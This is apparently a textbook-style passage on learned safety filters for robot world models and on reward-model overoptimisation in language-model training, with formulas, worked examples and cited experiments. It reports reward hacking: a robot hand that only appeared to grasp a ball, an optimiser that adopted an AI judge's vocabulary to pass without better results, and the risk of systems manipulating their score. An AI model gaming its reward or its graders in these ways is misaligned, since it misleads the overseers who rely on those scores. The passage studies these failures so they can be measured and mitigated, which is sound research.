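The filters described so far need a measurable state, such as a distance or a speed, and a model of how it changes. A robot arm pulling a block from a Jenga tower has two cameras and no such model. Nobody can write down which arrangements of pixels precede a collapse, and the contact between the blocks is hard to model by hand. Engineers therefore train a world model on recordings of the robot and use it to build a *latent safety filter*. The planner's objective still cannot alter this filter, but the filter is only as reliable as the world model's predictions.

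### How a latent safety filter learns

Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, describe how to train one from recordings:

1. An encoder compresses the camera images into a list of numbers $z$, the *latent state*.
2. A dynamics network learns to predict the next latent state from the current one and an action.
3. A classifier learns from labelled recordings which latent states show a failure, such as a fallen block. Its output $\ell(z)$ is negative for a failure and positive otherwise.
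4. A reinforcement-learning algorithm starts from recorded states and tries out actions inside the world model. These simulated sequences are called *imagined rollouts*. From them the algorithm learns a value $V(z)$, which tells the filter whether the robot can still avoid failure.

Leaving out a discount factor that helps training, the value satisfies

$$V(z) = \min\Big\{\ell(z),\; \max_a V(z')\Big\},$$

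where $z'$ is the predicted next state after action $a$. The value is the lowest margin the robot would pass through if it acted as safely as possible. If the safest sequence has margins of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.7, the value is 0.2. If every sequence leads through a failure, the value is negative, however well things go afterwards. States with a positive value play the part of the safe set.

The same training produces a fallback policy, which picks the action with the highest predicted value. At run time, the filter predicts the next latent state under the proposed action. It allows the action if that state's value exceeds a small threshold $\delta$, and otherwise applies the fallback. In the robot-arm experiments the latent state has 1,536 numbers, far more than the three or four variables that exact methods can handle.

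### The same wrong prediction in planner and filter

The filter uses the world model to learn its value function, to learn its fallback policy and to check each action. Seo and colleagues show how this can fail with a simulated car that drives at constant speed and can only steer. The training images never showed the car inside one of two forbidden areas. When the researchers used the model to predict a path into that area, the predicted car jumped to a safe place outside it. A filter that learns from such predictions will treat driving into the area as harmless.

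If the planner and the filter use the same world model, an error in that model would affect both, so they would fail together. A separate world model for the filter helps only if it makes different mistakes.

The filter picks the fallback action with the highest *predicted* value, so the optimizer's curse applies to the fallback as well.

### Ensemble disagreement in UNISafe

UNISafe, Seo and colleagues' remedy, treats off-distribution predictions as failures. Alongside the world model, they train an *ensemble*, a group of small networks that start from different random weights and all learn to predict the next latent state. They use ten networks for the car and five for the robot arm. The networks learn to make similar predictions where recordings are plentiful, but nothing in the training makes them agree where there are none. Disagreement therefore suggests that the world model's prediction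 is unreliable too.

Each network $k$ predicts a probability distribution $p_k$, since the same action can have several outcomes. The measure of disagreement among $K$ networks is

$$u = H\Big(\tfrac1K\sum_{k} p_k\Big) - \tfrac1K\sum_{k} H(p_k),$$

where $H$ is an entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. If all five networks predict the same wide distribution, the two terms are equal and $u$ is zero. The outcome is random, but the networks agree on how random it is. If each network predicts a narrow distribution in a different place, their average is wide and $u$ is large.

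The networks evaluate a state together with an action, because the predicted next state may look familiar, as it did when the car jumped to safety. In one test with the car, Seo and colleagues compared filters by balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on safe and on unsafe states. The filter scored 77% with a detector that used only predicted states and 94% with ensemble disagreement.

UNISafe then replaces the margin $\ell(z)$ with $\min\{\ell(z),\,\kappa(\varepsilon-u)\}$, where $\kappa$ is a positive constant. The new margin is negative if the classifier labels $z$ a failure or the disagreement $u$ exceeds the threshold $\varepsilon$. Because the value accounts for future margins, the filter can turn the robot back while it can still avoid unfamiliar states. If even the fallback action produces too much disagreement, the robot halts and waits for a person.

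### Setting the threshold with conformal prediction

To choose $\varepsilon$, Seo and colleagues use *conformal prediction*, a statistical method that turns past scores into a threshold with a known error rate. The basic version works as follows:

1. Set aside $N$ examples that no network has trained on, and compute a score for each.
2. Choose an acceptable miss rate $\alpha$.
3. Sort the scores and take the $\lceil(1-\alpha)(N+1)\rceil$-th smallest as the threshold $q$, where the brackets mean rounding up.

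A new score then satisfies

$$\Pr(s_{\text{new}} \le q) \ge 1-\alpha.$$

The method needs no assumption about the shape of the distribution, but it needs *exchangeability*, which means that the $N+1$ scores, including the new one, must be equally likely to occur in any order. Independent draws from one fixed distribution meet this condition. If there are no ties, the new score is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to $N+1$, and the guarantee follows by counting ranks. For Jenga, $N=30$ and $\alpha=0.1$, so the threshold is the 28th smallest score, and a new score is at or below it with probability 28/31, or about 90%.

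The steps of a movement are not exchangeable, because each depends on the one before. Seo and colleagues therefore give each trajectory a single score, which in the Jenga task is the level of disagreement that 90% of its steps stay below. With at least 90% probability, a new trajectory from the same distribution will have at least 90% of its steps under the calibrated threshold. That probability is an average over possible calibration sets. With only 30 calibration trajectories, the actual coverage varies between sets with a standard deviation of about five percentage points.

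The calibration trajectories are all familiar, so this guarantee bounds the rate of false alarms, in which the filter flags a familiar movement as unfamiliar. It does not bound *false acceptances*, in which the filter passes a dangerous unfamiliar movement, because nobody has a representative sample of such movements to calibrate on. Seo and colleagues say that their assurance covers this one component and not the filter as a whole.

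### Failure rates with and without UNISafe

The main comparison is with LatentSafe, an earlier filter that has a world model but ignores uncertainty. In the simulated task, a robot arm must pull the middle block out of a stack of three so that the top block lands on the bottom one. The task is repeated from 1,000 random starting positions. In the Jenga task, a real arm replays 50 recorded movements that had each made the tower collapse, and the filter must prevent another collapse.

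| Task | Failures without a filter | With LatentSafe | With UNISafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three blocks, controller trained by reinforcement learning | 41% | 30% | 20% |
| Three blocks, controller trained by imitation | 44% | 51% | 15% |
| Jenga replays | All, by selection | 82% | 8% |

With the imitation-trained controller, results were worse with LatentSafe than with no filter. When a trip closes a valve at the wrong moment, the main harm is lost production, but a learned fallback can itself topple the blocks.

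Seo and colleagues also tried other methods with the first controller. A filter trained only on successful recordings failed in 28% of runs. Two reinforcement-learning methods that give unfamiliar actions a lower value, without measuring uncertainty, failed in 33% and 41%. With a cruder measure of uncertainty, 18% of runs failed, slightly fewer than with UNISafe, but 28% timed out, compared with 8% for UNISafe. UNISafe's caution was also a drawback, since it overrode about 38% of actions, compared with 7% for LatentSafe.

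More data can remove the need for the ensemble. With only 1,000 expert trajectories of the car, none of which entered a dangerous state, LatentSafe's balanced accuracy was 50%, no better than guessing, and UNISafe's was 84%. After the researchers added 500 random trajectories, some of which included crashes, both filters reached 97%. The ensemble seems most useful when the recordings contain few failures, as is usual for machines that are expensive to break.

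### Errors that the whole ensemble shares

Suppose the true next state is $y$ and network $k$ predicts $y + b + e_k$, where $b$ is an error common to all the networks and $e_k$ is the network's own error. The predictions of networks $j$ and $k$ differ by $e_j - e_k$. Since $b$ cancels, the networks can agree perfectly however large it is. Adding more networks trained on the same data doesn't help detect $b$.

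Cao and Bansal (2026) give a simple example of such a check failing in *When World Models Lie*. They trained a world model on 1,500 trajectories of a simulated car, then added a slippery patch where the car goes 1.5 times as fast. Every network in UNISafe's ensemble had learned the old speed, so their disagreement stayed below the threshold until the car hit an obstacle.

Ensemble disagreement can also fail to reveal errors in long predictions. *Biased Dreams* (Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) tested the type of world model that UNISafe uses, a latent model, on four simulated control tasks and compared it with a conventional model that predicts joint positions and speeds directly. When the conventional model started from an unfamiliar state, its predictions became unstable and its ensemble disagreed strongly, which is a useful warning. The latent model's predictions instead drifted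 back towards states that were common in training, where disagreement fell even though the predicted path no longer matched the real one. When those states were also high-reward ones, the model predicted too much reward.

Berger and colleagues caution that their evidence for the drift itself is partly qualitative. UNISafe also has some protection against the drift. Its value keeps the lowest margin along the imagined path, so a large disagreement at the first unfamiliar step still counts even if later steps look familiar. But if the networks share the error at that first step, later steps are unlikely to reveal it.

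### Comparing predictions with what the cameras show

A robot can also find out that its model is wrong by looking at what happened. Cao and Bansal's filter does this at every step:

1. It encodes the new camera image as a latent state $z_t$, and measures the distance $e_t = \lVert z_t - \hat z_t\rVert$ from the state $\hat z_t$ that the world model had predicted.
2. It computes a radius $q_{t+1}$ from the errors so far.
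3. It predicts the next latent state under the proposed action, and searches all states within that radius for the one with the lowest value $V$.
4. It passes the action only if this lowest value exceeds $\delta$.

While the predictions are accurate, the radius can stay small and the filter interferes little. When the car entered the slippery patch, the error jumped, the radius grew, and the filter steered the car away in time.

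Comparing two learned quantities might not have worked. In *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference*, Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai (2026) adjust the threshold at which a filter switches to its fallback, and report fewer unsafe actions than with a fixed threshold. According to Cao and Bansal, this method compares the learned value with an updated estimate of the same value. In the slippery patch, the difference between the two stayed at zero for several steps because both came from the same wrong world model.

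Cao and Bansal's error signal also has limitations. The filter becomes more conservative only after the robot has taken at least one badly predicted step. The "observed" state also comes from a learned encoder, so if the encoder leaves out the glass door, the robot can walk towards it with no prediction error.

### The adaptive version and its long-run guarantee

A robot that drives onto a slippery patch is no longer drawing from the distribution it was calibrated on, so ordinary conformal prediction loses its guarantee. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, developed a version for data that change over time. The threshold $q_t$ is now the $(1-\alpha_t)$ quantile of past scores, and $\alpha_t$ changes after every step:

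$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \lambda(\alpha - \text{err}_t).$$

Here $\alpha$ is the target miss rate, $\lambda$ sets how fast the method adapts, and $\text{err}_t$ is 1 if the latest score exceeded its threshold and 0 otherwise. With Cao and Bansal's settings, $\alpha=0.2$ and $\lambda=0.05$, each miss lowers $\alpha_t$ by 0.04, which tends to widen the set of states the filter considers. Each success raises $\alpha_t$ by 0.01. Four successes therefore offset one miss, which gives a miss rate of 20%.

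Gibbs and Candès prove that, for any sequence of data whatsoever,

$$\left|\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\text{err}_t-\alpha\right| \le \frac{\max\{\alpha_1,\,1-\alpha_1\}+\lambda}{\lambda T}.$$

If $\alpha_t$ falls below zero, the threshold becomes infinite and no score can exceed it, so $\alpha_t$ rises again. For a similar reason, it can't go far above one. Since $\alpha_t$ stays within a fixed range, the terms $\alpha-\text{err}_t$ must nearly cancel over a long run. With the settings above, the right-hand side is $17/T$. After 1,000 steps, or just over a minute at 15 steps a second, the average of $\text{err}_t$ is within 1.7 percentage points of the target $\alpha$.

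Ordinary conformal prediction gives a probability for the next case if the data are exchangeable. The adaptive version doesn't need exchangeability, but it guarantees only an average over many steps. Gibbs and Candès tested it on stock-market volatility, where an average is a sensible goal. For Fannie Mae shares, the adaptive version stayed close to its target through the 2008 financial crisis, while a method with a fixed $\alpha$ did not.

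The infinite threshold is a problem for a robot because a filter that considered every possible latent state would always find a disastrous one and never let the planner act. Cao and Bansal therefore cap the radius at $q_{\max}$, which they choose by ordinary conformal prediction on whole trajectories, so the method again depends on exchangeability. On their real robot, the theorem guarantees with 75% probability that at most 45% of steps, plus the $17/T$ term, fall outside the radius. This bound is very loose, so the actual fraction may be much lower, but Cao and Bansal state that their method gives no formal safety guarantee. They also point out that the filter's interventions can break exchangeability if the calibration trajectories contain no recovery movements.

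### Throwing a tomato into a bin

Cao and Bansal tested four filters on a robot arm that had to use a dustpan to throw a tomato into a rubbish bin. They replayed successful and failed throws under three conditions, 480 runs in all. Under normal conditions, every filter rescued many of the failed throws. When the arm suddenly jerked the tomato out of the pan, UNISafe and the new filter still rescued many, but LatentSafe and the method of Huriot and colleagues prevented few failures. When the images arrived ten frames late, about two-thirds of a second, the best of the older filters rescued only half as many throws as the new one. The late images looked ordinary, so there was little to make UNISafe's networks disagree.

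The new filter was not the best on every measure. In a simulated task where an arm had to put a globe on a shelf without knocking over a vase, UNISafe had the fewest failures once the researchers disturbed the world model, but it did so largely by stalling, and many of its runs never finished. The new filter's search for the worst state also more than doubles the computing time, to about 40 milliseconds per step, which is still within the robot's limit of 67 milliseconds.

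### From 1% missed coverage to a hard limit

A miss rate of 1% would be much stricter than the settings in these experiments. But a robot that makes 20 decisions a second makes 72,000 in an hour, so a 1% miss rate would still leave about 720 decisions an hour uncovered. A filter with a valid bound on model error, like the ones in the previous section, leaves no decisions uncovered.

An uncovered decision is usually harmless, since the robot may be in open space, where a slightly larger error than expected has no effect. But the guarantee limits only the average miss rate, so all 720 misses could occur within the same 36 seconds, while the robot is carrying a pan of hot oil. The adaptive method would normally end such a run of misses by widening its set, but if the radius is capped, the run can continue for as long as the errors exceed the cap. A covered decision can also be unsafe, because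 the value function used to evaluate the covered states is learned too and can be wrong.

Choosing a tiny $\alpha$ does not solve this. In ordinary conformal prediction, $N$ calibration scores give a finite threshold only if $\alpha$ is at least $1/(N+1)$. With thirty trajectories, the lowest miss rate engineers can set is therefore 1 in 31. To allow one uncovered decision per 1,000 hours of operation, they would need about 72 million calibration scores, all exchangeable with the decisions the robot will face later.

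### Latent disturbances and the worst plausible outcome

Even a good world model may be unable to predict which of several outcomes will occur. A fried egg might slide off a spatula neatly or flip over, depending on how much oil is underneath, which the cameras cannot see. An ordinary latent filter averages over these outcomes, so it can miss a bad one when a good one is more likely. In *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models*, Seo and Bajcsy (2026) present LUCID, a method that trains the filter against the worst plausible outcome instead.

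During training, a second, adversarial network shifts the world model's predicted distribution to make failure more likely, while the safety policy learns to avoid failure anyway. To keep these predictions plausible, the shifted distribution must stay within a limit on its KL divergence from the original (a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another), and the resulting latent states must stay within a limit on how much they differ from those in the training data. Conformal prediction sets both limits from held-out trajectories.

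The filter's error rates depend heavily on the size of the permitted shift. In a test with a simulated car pushed sideways at random, the calibrated filter accepted 6.6% of unsafe states and rejected 2.3% of safe ones. Halving the permitted KL divergence raised the share of unsafe states accepted to 27%, and doubling it raised the share of safe states rejected to 73%.

In a simulated task, a robot arm had to tilt one block so that a second slid off it onto a third. Mass and friction varied. One controller failed in 54% of runs with no filter, 54% with an ordinary latent filter and 19% with LUCID. Without the requirement that states look familiar, the opponent could make the block fall whatever the robot did, and the filter never let the robot finish. In the fried-egg task, Seo and Bajcsy varied the friction by putting different kinds of tape on the spatula. They report that LUCID cut a real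 arm's failure rate from 44% to 13%.

LUCID cannot produce an outcome that the world model has never learned to represent. Its opponent faces penalties rather than strict limits, so some of its predictions may still be implausible. Seo and Bajcsy also warn that coverage may weaken as the opponent pushes predictions away from the calibration data.

| Filter | What makes it more cautious | When it finds the problem | What it can miss |
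|---|---|---|---|
| UNISafe | Networks disagree about a transition | Before the robot acts | Errors that all the networks share |
| Cao and Bansal's filter | Earlier predictions did not match the camera images | After the first bad prediction | A failure with no earlier warning, or an error larger than the cap |
| LUCID | A bad outcome lies close to the predicted one | During training | Outcomes missing from the world model |

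The failure rates of the three methods are not comparable, because the tasks differ and Seo and Bajcsy did not test LUCID against the other two. The methods have different enough weaknesses that combining them might work better than using any one alone. For instance, LUCID's more pessimistic value function could replace the ordinary one in Cao and Bansal's filter. All three would still depend on the same encoder and failure labels. A cap on the arm's speed or motor force would hold even if those were wrong, but it wouldn't check whether the egg has landed the right way up.

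## Why a learned reward model fails under optimisation

It is hard to measure whether an answer is helpful or honest, so developers of language models collect human judgements of answers and train a *reward model* to imitate those judgements. The model's score for an answer is the *proxy reward*, and the quality that developers want the score to measure is the *true reward*. An optimiser looks for answers with a high proxy reward, so it tends to find answers that the reward model overrates.

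### Training on comparisons

Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe the usual procedure:

1. Developers fine-tune a language model on examples of good answers.
2. This starting model writes two answers to each of many prompts, and a person picks the better one.
3. The reward model learns to give the preferred answers higher scores.
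4. An optimiser uses the scores to obtain better answers.

Step 3 normally relies on the *Bradley–Terry model*, which assumes that the probability of a person preferring answer $a$ to answer $b$ depends on the difference between their rewards:

$$P(a \succ b) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(a)-r(b))}}.$$

Training minimises the average of $-\log P(\text{preferred} \succ \text{rejected})$ over the recorded comparisons. If the reward model scores two answers 2 and 1, it predicts a 73% chance that a person will prefer the first. The loss is 0.31 if the person preferred the first answer and 1.31 if they preferred the second. Adding 100 to both scores changes neither the prediction nor the loss, so the scores have no natural zero.

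Step 4 has two common forms. *Reinforcement learning* changes the language model's weights so that high-scoring answers become more probable. *Best-of-N* leaves the weights unchanged, draws $N$ answers to the same prompt and returns the one with the highest score.

### The missing gauge

The optimiser here chooses an answer and the reward model predicts its quality, just as the reactor's optimiser chose a feed rate and its model predicted the pressure. The text of the answer is known exactly, so the error comes from the objective and not from the dynamics or the state estimate.

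When the reactor's model was wrong, the controller still cut the feed because the gauge showed 13 bar, but no instrument measures the true reward of each answer. People can grade a sample, but an optimiser produces far more answers than they can read. People also make mistakes when grading. For example, a robot hand trained on human feedback learned to position itself so that it only appeared to grasp a ball.

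Developers therefore cannot use a trip that acts when the true reward falls too low. Any outside limit has to use something they can measure, such as how far the answers have moved from those of the starting model, or the score of a separately trained classifier.

### Overoptimisation in 2022

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) studies the problem using a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model in place of people, which avoids paying for huge numbers of human judgements. The gold model's score is defined as the true reward, so the true reward is known. The researchers used the gold model to label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller proxy models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on most of these labels. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and tracked the gold score.

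The gold score first rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. This is *overoptimisation*. Gao and colleagues plotted the scores against $d$, the square root of the KL divergence of the optimised answers from the starting model's. Two simple curves fitted the gold scores:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}N}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

The coefficient $\alpha$ describes the initial gain and $\beta$ the later loss, and each method has its own values. Setting the slope to zero gives the turning points, $d = \alpha/2\beta$ for best-of-N and $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ for reinforcement learning. For example, with $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$, best-of-N peaks at $d = 2$, or about 150 draws. Losing the whole gain would take about 24 million draws. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula after seeing data for up to 1,000 draws, and it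 then predicted the results for up to 60,000.

Larger proxy models had a smaller $\beta$. More training comparisons also helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 were hardly better than chance. A language model with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

Results for single prompts can be more erratic than the averages suggest. For the prompt "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the best of 10 answers was "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. With 100 draws, the proxy's top choice was a rambling answer about a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. With 30,000 draws, it was a pothole, which the gold model scored slightly above the sponge.

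### Goodhart's law

The adage behind these results is Goodhart's law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." A taxonomy by Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguishes four ways this can happen, and Gao and colleagues apply it to reward models:

- **Regressional:** the score equals the true reward plus noise, so choosing a high score partly means choosing lucky noise. This is the optimizer's curse again.
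- **Extremal:** the score is accurate on ordinary answers but not on extreme ones. Longer answers may be better up to a point, and a reward model that has seen only fairly short ones may keep rewarding length beyond it.
- **Causal:** the score uses a feature that accompanies quality without producing it. Informative answers tend to be long, but padding an answer does not make it informative.
- **Adversarial:** the optimised system actively manipulates the score.

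Regressional error alone does not explain the downturn. If true reward and noise are independent and normally distributed with equal variance, an answer that scores 4 points above average is on average 2 points better than average, so higher-scoring answers are still better on average. Gao and colleagues attribute the downturn mainly to extremal error, since optimisation produces answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. They thought their language models were too weak for adversarial manipulation and warned that the fitted curves might not hold for stronger ones.

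### How a rare, overrated answer wins

Suppose a reward model scores 999 in every 1,000 answers exactly right, and the true rewards of these answers are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The remaining answer has a true reward of 0 but contains a phrase that raises its score to 1.1.

By ordinary standards this reward model is excellent. Its average error is 0.0011, and it ranks at least 99.8% of random pairs correctly. A validation set of 500 pairs would contain about one pair with a flawed answer. But in best-of-N a flawed answer wins whenever at least one turns up:

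| Answers drawn | Chance that a flawed answer wins | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.50 |
| 10 | 1.0% | 0.90 |
| 31 | 3.1% | 0.94 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 0.90 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 0.37 |
| 10,000 | over 99.99% | under 0.001 |

Making the flaw ten times rarer only delays the fall in true reward. The peak moves to about 100 draws, and by 100,000 draws the true reward is again close to zero. An optimiser that could reliably find the highest-scoring answer would return a flawed one immediately, however rare such answers were.

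*Regret* is the gap between the best achievable true reward and the true reward the optimised system obtains. Here regret approaches its maximum of 1 even though the average error is tiny. Fluri, Lang and colleagues state the general point in the title of their 2024 paper, *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions: Low Training Error Does Not Guarantee Low Regret*.

A guarantee is possible if the reward model's error is small on *every* answer, not just on average. If no score is off by more than $\varepsilon$, the highest-scoring answer is at most $2\varepsilon$ worse than the best one, because its score can be at most $\varepsilon$ too high and the best answer's score at most $\varepsilon$ too low. However, no set of comparisons can confirm that the error is this small for every possible text.

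Reinforcement learning can magnify a local error in a similar way. With the usual penalty on KL divergence, the optimal policy multiplies each answer's starting probability by $e^{\hat r/\lambda}$ and rescales, where $\hat r$ is the score and $\lambda$ is the weight of the penalty. If $\lambda = 0.1$, overrating an answer by one point multiplies its probability relative to a correctly scored answer by about 22,000. *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (2026) notes that the standard regression error does not suit a score that developers will exponentiate. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) uses the term *reward-model generalisation gap* for the difference between a reward model's accuracy on its training distribution and its accuracy on the optimised system's answers, and recommends inspecting examples with extreme scores during training.

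### Errors that do no harm

A large error can also be harmless. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, gives the example of a score that equals the true reward plus a constant. Even if the constant is 100, every answer keeps its rank, so best-of-N picks the same answers it would have picked with the true reward. The constant can even differ between prompts, because best-of-N only compares answers to the same prompt. Stretching the scale doesn't change best-of-N's choices either, as long as the order is preserved. It can affect reinforcement learning, which weighs a small chance of a very high score against a large chance of a moderate one.

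Failure therefore depends on whether the reward model overrates bad answers relative to good ones and whether the optimiser can reach the overrated answers. These answers can be close to the system's usual behaviour. In a case Wahi describes, an optimiser that rewrote prompts adopted an AI judge's preferred vocabulary. The judge went from passing 23.1% of explanations to passing 80.0%, but the system's precision at identifying defects did not change.

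### When best-of-N rises, peaks or falls

A fall in true reward is common but not universal. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, work out when it happens under best-of-N. They replace each score with its rank $u$ among the starting model's answers, from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest. If $r(u)$ is the average true reward at rank $u$, the average true reward of best-of-N is

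$$f(N) = \int_0^1 r(u)\,N u^{N-1}\,du.$$

As $N$ grows, the weight $N u^{N-1}$ shifts towards the top ranks, so the shape of $r$ determines what more sampling does:

| True reward near the lowest scores | True reward near the highest scores | Effect of stronger selection |
|---|---|---|
| Rises with the score | Rises with the score | Steady improvement |
| Rises | Falls | Improvement, then decline |
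| Falls | Rises | Decline, then improvement |
| Falls | Falls | Steady decline |

Khalaf and colleagues conclude that, for any bounded true reward, the average true reward has at most one turning point as the number of draws $N$ increases. This seems too general. For $r(u) = u - u^{10} + \tfrac12 u^{100}$, the average is 0.53 at $N=3$, falls to 0.31 at $N=50$ and then rises towards 0.5, so it turns twice. The conclusion does hold if $r$ changes direction at most once. The table also allows a selection strength below one draw, but in practice $N$ starts at 1, so if true reward begins to fall at a low enough rank, every extra draw lowers the average true reward.

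Khalaf and colleagues trained small reward models on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons labelled by a gold model, sometimes with a quarter of the labels wrong, then scored 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts. When true reward peaked as the number of answers drawn, $N$, increased, they could stop at the peak by choosing the right $N$, or use a softer rule that sometimes returns a lower-scoring answer. In a simulation where the score was misleading only for the top 5% of answers, the softer rule gave about 10% more true reward than best-of-$N$ from around 50 draws onwards.

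HedgeTune, their algorithm for finding the peak, needs a sample of answers with known true rewards. Developers might get those rewards from an expensive evaluator, but the chosen $N$ is only as good as that evaluator.

### Proxies that cannot be hacked

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, ask when a proxy reward is safe no matter how strongly a system optimises it. They call a proxy *unhackable* if raising its expected value can never lower the expected true reward.

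In their example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point of true reward. A proxy that rewards only cleaning the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the bedroom and kitchen. A proxy that rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, as long as the robot doesn't choose at random which rooms to clean.

If the robot can choose its actions at random, the second proxy fails as well. Cleaning only the attic earns 1 point under both the proxy and the true reward. Always cleaning the kitchen and cleaning the attic 90% of the time earns 0.9 points under the proxy but 1.9 under the true reward. Switching from the second behaviour to the first therefore raises the proxy reward but lowers the true reward.

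Skalse and colleagues prove that this is typical. A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions. Over all random policies in a finite environment, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks the policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is the same for every policy. Considering only nearly optimal policies does not help. Useful unhackable proxies exist for a finite set of policies. The best-of-N policies with at most 1,000 draws form such a set, but the theorem does not imply that a reward model trained on comparisons will be one of these proxies.

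The definition is strict, as Skalse and colleagues acknowledge. It counts a proxy as hackable even if its only flaw is giving a low score to some excellent policy that an optimiser would probably never find. A hackable proxy may also work well in practice. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines reward hacking more practically, as optimisation that leaves the policy with a lower true reward than it started with. In the example with the flawed phrase, score and true reward have a correlation of 0.99 under the starting model, yet best-of-N leads to reward hacking by this definition from about 700 draws.

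### Measurements from 2026

The 2022 experiments gave no clear law for the effect of more comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters, trained proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, and drew up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts. The highest gold reward that each proxy could achieve grew roughly as $\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons.

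A simple argument explains why the growth is so slow. Each comparison involves two answers, so $M$ comparisons carry information about at most $2M$ of them. If true rewards are normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$, the best of that many random answers is on average at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\log(1+2M)}$$

above the mean. With 600 comparisons the ceiling is 3.8 standard deviations, and with 300,000 it is 5.2. Doubling it again would take more than $10^{22}$ comparisons. In this idealised model, the data say nothing about the remaining answers, so further optimisation cannot distinguish good ones from bad ones.

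The formula explained 97–99% of the variation in the peaks when the labels were noise-free. A plain $\log M$ fit almost as well, so the exact form is less certain than the slow growth. The true rewards were also not quite normally distributed, and the labels came from a model rather than from people.

In some newer reward models, called *generative*, a language model writes out a judgement instead of producing only a number. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) reports that the peak gold rating rises with the size of both the judge and the system it trains. The paper cautions that this is not a universal law. The study covers only 16 configurations, with no repeated runs, and it used the same evaluator to measure the peaks and to select the training checkpoints.

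### Ensembles and pessimistic scores

Developers can train an ensemble of reward models, much like UNISafe's ensemble of prediction networks, and use either the lowest score or their average score minus a penalty for disagreement between the models.

Suppose five reward models give the tornado answer scores of 3.0, 2.9, 0.2, 3.1 and 2.8, and the sponge answer scores between 1.5 and 1.9. The tornado answer has the higher average, but the sponge answer has the higher minimum. As with UNISafe, errors that all the models share go undetected. For example, if the longer answer won most of the training comparisons, every model would probably reward length.

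Experiments seem to support this. A 2023 paper by Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues reports in its title that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking". Pessimism also has some theoretical support. Aouad and colleagues cite a result that, for linear reward models, optimising the ordinary estimate can fail where optimising a pessimistic one succeeds, provided the comparisons cover the relevant answers. But pessimism also rejects good answers just because they are unusual. *Whether or Where?* (2026) describes a method, Best-of-Tails, that estimates the shape of the upper tail of the scores to decide how pessimistic to be.

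Even when the score is pessimistic, the optimiser maximises it, so with enough draws it may find answers that all the reward models overrate.

### Retraining on the shifted answers

Developers can also retrain the reward model as the answers change. Ackermann and colleagues show that more comparisons from the starting model are not always enough. Suppose quality rises with length up to 200 words and then falls, but the reward model can represent only a straight line. If the starting model's answers are 50 to 150 words long, the best-fitting line slopes upwards, however many such answers are added. Reinforcement learning then keeps making the answers longer, even past 200 words.

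Their remedy, *off-policy corrected reward modelling*, reuses the old comparisons but gives more weight to those that resemble the current model's answers. The weight of a comparison between answers $a$ and $b$ is

$$w = \frac{\pi_{\text{now}}(a)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(a)} \cdot \frac{\pi_{\text{now}}(b)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(b)},$$

where $\pi(a)$ is the probability that a model writes $a$. If both answers have become ten times more probable, the comparison counts 100 times as much. On average the weighted loss equals the loss on fresh comparisons from the current model, so the method needs no new labels. Retraining after every update would be too expensive, so Ackermann and colleagues retrain at intervals. They report significantly better results than with standard methods on a summarisation task and a chatbot task.

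The correction becomes unreliable as the model moves further away. The error bound grows in proportion to the largest weight and shrinks only with the square root of the number of comparisons. If the largest weight is 100, developers need up to 10,000 times as many comparisons for the same bound. Reweighting cannot reveal a flaw that no recorded comparison contains. In the example with the flawed phrase, there is about a 55% chance that none of 300 comparisons would contain it.

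New human labels can reveal such flaws, because people then judge the answers that the optimiser produces. Gao and colleagues estimate the benefit for reinforcement learning by splitting the distance $d$ into $k$ equal rounds, with a new reward model for each. If the coefficients stay the same, the final reward rises by $\beta d \log k$ and the turning point moves $k$ times further out. This can't continue indefinitely, and they expect the formula to fail for large $k$. Retraining also leaves the regressional error in place. People still discover a flaw only after the system has produced a flawed answer, which may be harmful, much as the reactor's operators learned the true gain at 13 bar.

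*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves, under its assumptions, that a system optimising its repaired reward will have an expected true reward at least as high as that of a chosen reference policy. This guarantee covers only the average, so a system could satisfy it while giving slightly better answers to most prompts and a dangerous answer to one in a million.

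## Limiting how far the optimiser may move from trusted behaviour

Graders can estimate a reward model's average error by checking a random sample of the starting model's answers. Optimisation makes that estimate unreliable because it shifts probability towards answers that the starting model rarely gives. If the optimiser can shift probability only by a limited amount, the estimate still implies a bound on the error after optimisation.

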